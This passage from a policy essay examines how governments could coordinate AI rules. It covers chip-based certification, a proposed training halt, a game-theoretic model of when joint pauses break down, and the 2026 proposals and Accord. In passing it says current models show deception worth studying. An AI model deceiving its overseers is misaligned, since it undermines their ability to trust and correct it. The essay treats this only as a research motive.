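| Stronger defences | Launching ordinary fraud and cyberattacks from a haven | Using a haven to prepare a rare attack that does enormous harm if it succeeds once |

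## Which coordinated rules could bind developers

National laws leave gaps, and premise (6) of the objection is that only coordinated rules can bind developers. Testing this premise requires examining what governments could promise one another and how long they would have reason to keep those promises.

### What governments could agree on

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would certify jurisdictions instead of companies. It would check whether each government had adopted and was enforcing agreed minimum standards for AI. Members would refuse to buy goods made with AI from uncertified jurisdictions or to sell AI chips to those jurisdictions.

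Money laundering rules already work somewhat like this. In March 2022 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, put the United Arab Emirates on its "grey list" of countries that need closer monitoring. Banks elsewhere are more suspicious of customers from listed countries. The Emirates tightened enforcement and came off the list in February 2024, which is encouraging because it is also the most plausible haven for AI developers. But the threat to stop buying goods is weaker than the threat to stop selling chips, because customs officers would struggle to tell whether a company had used AI to design a shirt.

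Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes enforcing shared rules mainly by controlling access to chips. Governments would first require companies to report large training runs, and later to get approval for them. An international agency, modelled on the IAEA, which inspects nuclear plants, would monitor these national systems. Under a separate agreement, a country without a certified system could not import advanced chips, which would make it hard for that country to become a haven for training runs. Malaysia, for example, where Chinese companies have rented chips, would have to supervise such runs or lose its supply of advanced chips.

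Auditors could check for undeclared training runs without reading anybody's code. In one method that Belfield describes, an auditor sends a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run, and the auditor learns nothing else about its work.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose halting the development of more capable AI, perhaps for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that expects AI far more capable than humans to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. Their agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 computing operations and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Several companies have already exceeded the upper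 limit. DeepSeek's R1, for example, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could keep more than 16 top-end chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored building.

Governments could also just pass similar laws and recognise one another's safety certificates, as Marwala suggests.

| Design | Who must join | What members promise | How others detect a breach | What outsiders lose |
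|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified jurisdictions, from Trager and colleagues | Large markets and chip exporters | To enforce minimum standards on civilian AI | Audits of each government's oversight | Sales of goods made with AI, and chips |
| Agency and chip agreement, from Belfield | Countries that make chips or chip equipment | To supervise large training runs | Chip registers, usage reports and data-centre audits | Advanced chips |
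| Halt, from Scher and colleagues | The United States and China, then nearly everyone | To ban large training runs and some AI research | Inspectors, intelligence agencies, interviews and whistleblowers | Chips and trade, and possibly the project itself |
| Matching national laws | Countries that host developers | To impose similar duties to test and report | Each government checks its own companies | Recognition of their safety certificates |

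Matching laws are the easiest coordinated rules to agree on, and US states have partly matched theirs without a treaty. Such laws are probably enough for testing and reporting, which cost developers little. They would do much less to maintain a limit on how capable a model may be, because a country that ignored the limit would lose little and might attract developers.

### How long a leader can pause alone

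Premise (6) implies that one country's restraint is useless if its rivals continue. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower to find out how long restraint can last. The follower's progress each month has two parts, its own research and a fixed fraction of the remaining gap, which it closes by learning from the leader. In symbols,

dB/dt = a + δ × (A − B)

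where A is the leader's capability, B is the follower's, a is the follower's own research and δ is the fraction of the gap it closes by learning. In the full model, a grows as the follower gets more computing power and better models.

Suppose a follower is 100 points behind the leader and gains 3.4 points a month from its own work (a), plus 13.3 per cent of the remaining gap a month from copying (δ). At first it gains nearly 17 points a month, which puts it six months behind a leader moving at the same speed. If the leader halts, the gap falls to about 31 points after six months but takes another six to close, because the follower has less and less left to copy. The catch-up time is ln(1 + δ × gap ÷ a) ÷ δ, or 12 months. A follower that gained nearly 17 points a month throughout, without copying, would need only about six.

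Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and used them to calculate the copying rate. At that rate, copying provides 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress in the full model. Nobody has measured the real share, so a government that relied on having a year before the follower caught up would be taking a considerable risk.

If the assumption is right, the leader can greatly reduce the risk by pausing alone. In the model, the probability of a catastrophe is 80 per cent when both countries race. If the leader pauses for 12 months while safety research continues, it falls to 29 per cent, and if both countries pause for 12 months, it falls to 27 per cent. An agreement therefore adds little in the first year, but it can last longer, and a joint pause of 24 months reduces the risk to 7 per cent.

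These figures also depend heavily on the assumption that the first country to finish developing very advanced AI ends the danger from the other. If the follower finishes anyway, the risk is 94 per cent after the leader's 12-month pause and 79 per cent even after a joint pause of 24 months. In that case, an agreement that only delays the follower, without making its work safer, achieves much less.

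Slowing AI development in one country can also make the world less safe. Gan tests a rule that slows a developer whenever the monthly risk from its models reaches a ceiling. The rule cuts the leader's own risk from 75 to 65 per cent if nobody else is developing AI, but if the follower is racing, global risk rises from 80 to 97 per cent. This is because the ceiling slows the leader mostly near the end, when models are most dangerous, which lets the follower catch up with equally dangerous models and less safety knowledge.

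The remedy is to slow down earlier. A rule that fixes capability research at 5 per cent of computing and safety research at 25 per cent spreads the delay over the whole period and lowers the global risk to 41 per cent. But a foreign follower would overtake after about 14 months if developers used the allocation Gan found earlier for three companies under a common rule, which put only 0.06 per cent into capability research. A national rule that binds every developer in the country can therefore help or do harm, depending on when it slows them down.

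### Why a joint pause gets harder to keep

Suppose both countries pause. Neither trains better models, so the gap stays the same, but both keep buying chips. If computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's earlier model, a secret project that starts two years into the pause has far more computing power than one that starts on the first day, and it catches up in 5.7 months instead of 12. The other country then has less time to discover the project and respond.

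Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one country cheats and its rival doesn't find out in time to respond, the cheater gets 3.2 and the rival gets 0.6. If the rival finds out in time, it restarts its own programme and both get the racing payoff of 1.0. If the probability of this is p, the expected payoff from cheating is 3.2 − 2.2p, which is less than the 2.5 from pausing when p is above about 32 per cent.

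Monitoring must therefore have at least a 32 per cent chance of exposing a secret project before the project catches up. The shorter the catch-up time, the faster monitoring has to work, and the more it costs. Each country gains 1.5 by pausing together instead of racing, so it won't pay more than that for monitoring. At the price Gan assumes, monitoring that costs 1.5 takes 18 months on average to expose a cheat.

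| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Slowest monitoring that deters cheating (average time to detection) | Payoff from pausing, after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 27 months | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months | 0.70 |

By month 24, a country would do better by racing, which has a payoff of 1.0, than by paying for enough monitoring. The two payoffs are equal in month 18.9, when the catch-up time has fallen to 6.89 months. After that, cooperation is no longer supportable, even though neither country's models have improved. The next table shows how this date moves when one assumption changes.

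| Assumption changed | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supportable |
| Restarting after a detection takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| AI progress at full speed takes twice as long | 19.1 |
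| The leader would win 60 per cent of control in a race, not half | 2.9 |
| The follower has as much computing as the leader but copies nothing | Never supportable |

Shared safety research makes the joint pause safer and therefore more valuable. This makes cheating less tempting, and both countries can justify spending more on catching it. The research programme also needs checking, but the inspectors who monitor the pause could probably do that too.

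Near-equal rivals have less time because a follower with plenty of computing power doesn't depend on copying the leader, and its own research doesn't slow down as the gap closes. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is affordable only if monitoring costs less than Gan assumes. If the two countries are also equal in capability, any secret progress immediately puts the cheating country ahead, so agreement is possible only if a small lead isn't worth much. Cooperation lasts until month 12.4 if a lead must reach 12 months to be decisive, but never starts if six months is enough.

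Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, and says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, so the dates are not forecasts. The results also depend on how dangerous the countries think a race would be. If they accept the scenario's 80 per cent risk, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart a race, so its threat to respond isn't believable, and cooperation can be sustained only between months 6.1 and 10.4. If the risk is 28 per cent, pausing isn't worth the cost of monitoring after the first few days. I trust the direction of the effect, since more chips surely make a secret project faster, but not the number of months.

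Deterrence in this model is also a low standard, because it makes cheating unattractive on average but a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68 per cent of the time. To cut that to 10 per cent at the start of the pause, monitoring would have to expose a cheat within about five months on average. On Gan's figures, such monitoring would cost each country 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. Governments that want near-certainty, as they usually do in arms control, would need much cheaper inspections before they signed.

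### How many states must join

As long as advanced chips come from a few places, rules for the most capable models need perhaps half a dozen governments as members. Belfield notes that many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies, whereas each item on the list of controlled nuclear goods has between six and 59 manufacturers. A Dutch company is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. Taiwan makes most of the chips, South Korea most of the fast memory they need, and Japan and the United States much of the other equipment. Those five governments could deny large numbers of advanced chips to almost any country except China. China has to be a member because it makes its own chips and has several developers close to the frontier.

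Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too, but nobody enforced the rules elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. A pause by both countries would therefore buy some time, but the rest of the world would have to join before then. Most other countries could be persuaded. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-depleting chemicals, banned trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed outside, and every UN member eventually joined.

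Chips that companies have already bought are harder to control because an export ban doesn't affect them. Scher and colleagues would have intelligence agencies and police search for them, using sales records, electricity use and informers. They argue that voluntary declarations would not be enough, since each of the two main powers would assume that the other was hiding chips.

An agreement quickly comes to need more members if developers can do more with fewer chips. According to the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run of 10^22 operations would achieve what takes 10^24 today. Sixteen current top-end chips could finish the smaller run in about two weeks. Almost any country, and many companies and universities, could then do what the agreement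 was meant to prevent without being noticed.

This is why the proposed halt also covers research, including work on new training methods. I find this the hardest part of the plan to imagine governments accepting, but without it a limit on computing loses most of its effect within a few years. Belfield acknowledges a similar weakness in his institutions, which he says would be much less attractive if algorithms improved a great deal or if developers learned to train one model across many scattered sites.

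A few governments would be enough for now to cap the most capable models, but controlling a fixed capability, such as skill at hacking, would take more governments every year.

### More time to negotiate, but with more parties

Slow AI progress ought to help negotiators, because treaties are usually slow to negotiate. The Chemical Weapons Convention took about twelve years to negotiate and came into effect more than four years later. If AI goes from automating programmers to surpassing scientists in 18 months, governments won't conclude a treaty of that kind in time, and the most one could hope for is a quick deal between the leading powers. A proper treaty is possible if the transition takes fifteen years.

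But in fifteen years there would be more capable developers and more chips to find. The leaders' advantage might also be smaller, and nearly equal rivals find it harder to trust each other to hold back. In Gan's model, doubling the period of rapid progress moves the last month of cooperation only from 18.9 to 19.1. Slow progress would give diplomats more time to write an agreement, but the agreement would not last much longer once in force.

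How long an agreement lasts also depends on why progress is slow. If chips are scarce, there are fewer potential members and the agreement lasts longer. If a 12-month lead is decisive, Gan's formula for equal rivals puts the agreement's end at month 12.4 when computing doubles every six months and at about month 22 when it doubles every year. If progress is slow because the research is hard, companies may keep buying chips at full speed while followers catch up. That would weaken an agreement because there would be more parties and each could cheat faster.

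It is also unclear whether governments should use the extra time to wait. Scher and colleagues argue that they shouldn't, because once somebody has trained a dangerous model, inspectors have to control how people use it as well as what they train, which is far more intrusive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives a reason why waiting was right until recently. He thinks slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, and he compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models show deception and other faults worth studying, so a year or two gained now could be much more useful.

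Amodei's point is a good defence of the slow-progress case as it stood three years ago. It is less reassuring now, because an agreement about models may be harder to reach by the time developers can learn the most from them.

### Proposals and reactions since July 2026

In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. Amodei proposed three steps in September, seven months after his company, Anthropic, dropped its own promise to pause.

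1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same continuous access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
3. The United States and other democracies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify it.

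Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. The second needs governments, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. The third is like a much milder version of the US-China pact, because Amodei wants companies to keep training models, but more slowly.

On 29 September President Trump and six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists them as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The Accord calls for four layers of control:

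- the company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use
- an internal team checks that this monitoring works
- an external auditor checks it again
- an independent committee of the board oversees all of them.

The Accord covers training as well as release, so its terms apply even to models that a company never sells, which conditions on market access mostly do not cover. But it creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters it was only a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility for safety. The Accord does not test premise (6), because it has no foreign signatories and no limit on speed.

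In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and pacing more generally. The speed limit would be new. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that states should stay free to pass stricter laws, but calls the safety standards Anthropic holds up as an example "woefully inadequate".

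China's view is harder to establish. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai concluded that an earlier Anthropic proposal for a conditional pause would need both the United States and China to be viable. It also described the company's safety message as long-term positioning, in line with the Chinese press's view that Anthropic is protecting its business. In July 2025, the Chinese government announced its own plan for a World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai, which would give developing countries more say than a coalition of democracies would.

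The US and China have had some official contact on AI. Amodei welcomes the steps the White House took in September towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and IFP wants the two governments to use their existing AI dialogue to prepare ways of verifying a slowdown. A hotline wouldn't bind either country, but a country that can't report an accident to its rival is unlikely to let the rival's inspectors into its data centres.

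### A gift to China, or to the incumbents?

The usual American criticism of these proposals is that they would hand the lead to China. A halt by the United States alone would do so once the American lead ran out. Scher and colleagues concede that even their joint agreement would give up that lead, but they think the agreement is worth the loss. Amodei responds that the United States should keep its export controls on chips while seeking a deal. Mowshowitz adds that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

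Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop, but objects that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Nobody has said how far ahead China would have to be, or for how long, for a better model to give it military dominance. Gan's model has the same weakness, because it counts even a temporary overtaking as a decisive gain. In its main example, a leader that waited the full 36 months would still finish first. If only finishing first matters, a Chinese breakout would be less of a threat, and an agreement would be easier to keep.

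Export controls can both help and hurt the prospects of a deal. If they slow the follower's research, the follower takes longer to catch up, which gives the leader more time to respond. In the model, cutting the follower's own research by a quarter raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5. But if the controls also make the follower expect to lose a race, it may expect less from an agreement, since its share of control under the agreement reflects its bargaining position. Cheating then becomes more tempting, and cooperation ends much sooner. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI because the leaders shape its rules and norms. If Chinese officials believe this, they have good reason to question what they would gain from signing an agreement.

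The other accusation is that such rules protect the leading companies. A halt would do so in one respect, because they could keep selling their existing models while nobody was allowed to build better ones. A speed limit agreed among six companies would look much like a cartel. Amodei acknowledges that people accuse his company of regulatory capture. The danger is smaller if the duties apply only above a high threshold of computing power, so that start-ups escape them, and if a public authority, not the companies, sets the limit. Some danger remains, which is a reason to be suspicious of any version in which the leading companies write the standards themselves, as the Accord invites them to do.

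### Other objections to coordination

Governments that negotiate a common standard may settle for whatever the least willing of them will accept. New York, for example, weakened its law to match California's. Governments could instead agree on a minimum and let members go further, as international bank rules do. This works for testing, because a country that tests more carefully loses little. It works less well for limits on the speed of AI development, because a country that goes slower than the agreed pace falls behind the others. Countries would probably go as fast as the limit allowed, and would find it hard to depart from a badly chosen one.

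Members may also cheat. Koonin doubted treaties because a training run in a rented data centre looks like any other large computation. Inspectors with physical access to the chips could tell the difference more reliably. Scher and colleagues note that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the research, so interviews and whistleblowers could also reveal a lot. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* argues that technical verification would let the two countries cooperate without naive trust, as it did for nuclear weapons. But the tools are at an early stage, and China has so far been unwilling to give outsiders access to confidential weights.

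Inspections don't help if a country breaks the rules openly. Scher and colleagues would start with sanctions and leave governments free to disrupt the project by other means, presumably including sabotage or force. That threat might stop a small state, but carrying it out against China or the United States could start a war. Between those two main members, the agreement would therefore depend on each one's ability to resume its own programme.

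An authority strong enough to prevent dangerous projects could abuse its power. Members would have to track chips, watch researchers and inspect private data centres, and two governments would initially decide what everyone else may train. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because whoever controlled a superintelligence, perhaps fewer than ten people, could hold power permanently. That will convince someone who expects superintelligence soon, but anyone who expects slow progress would be accepting the surveillance now to avert a danger that may be decades away. The Toda Peace Institute proposes giving this authority to a body with wider legitimacy that would work with the United Nations. Adding members would make it harder for the two governments to abuse the system, but it would also make decisions harder to reach.

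Finally, governments could commit to rules before anyone understands the technology. A limit of 10^24 operations might forbid harmless models, or permit dangerous ones once algorithms improve. An agreement can allow for this by making its limits adjustable. Under the Montreal Protocol, a two-thirds majority that includes most rich and most developing countries can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, and the change binds every member without a new treaty. An AI agreement would need a procedure that could also loosen limits and that worked within months, because the time available to respond to a breach keeps getting shorter. Gan suggests requiring faster detection as a pause goes on, or scheduling an earlier restart.
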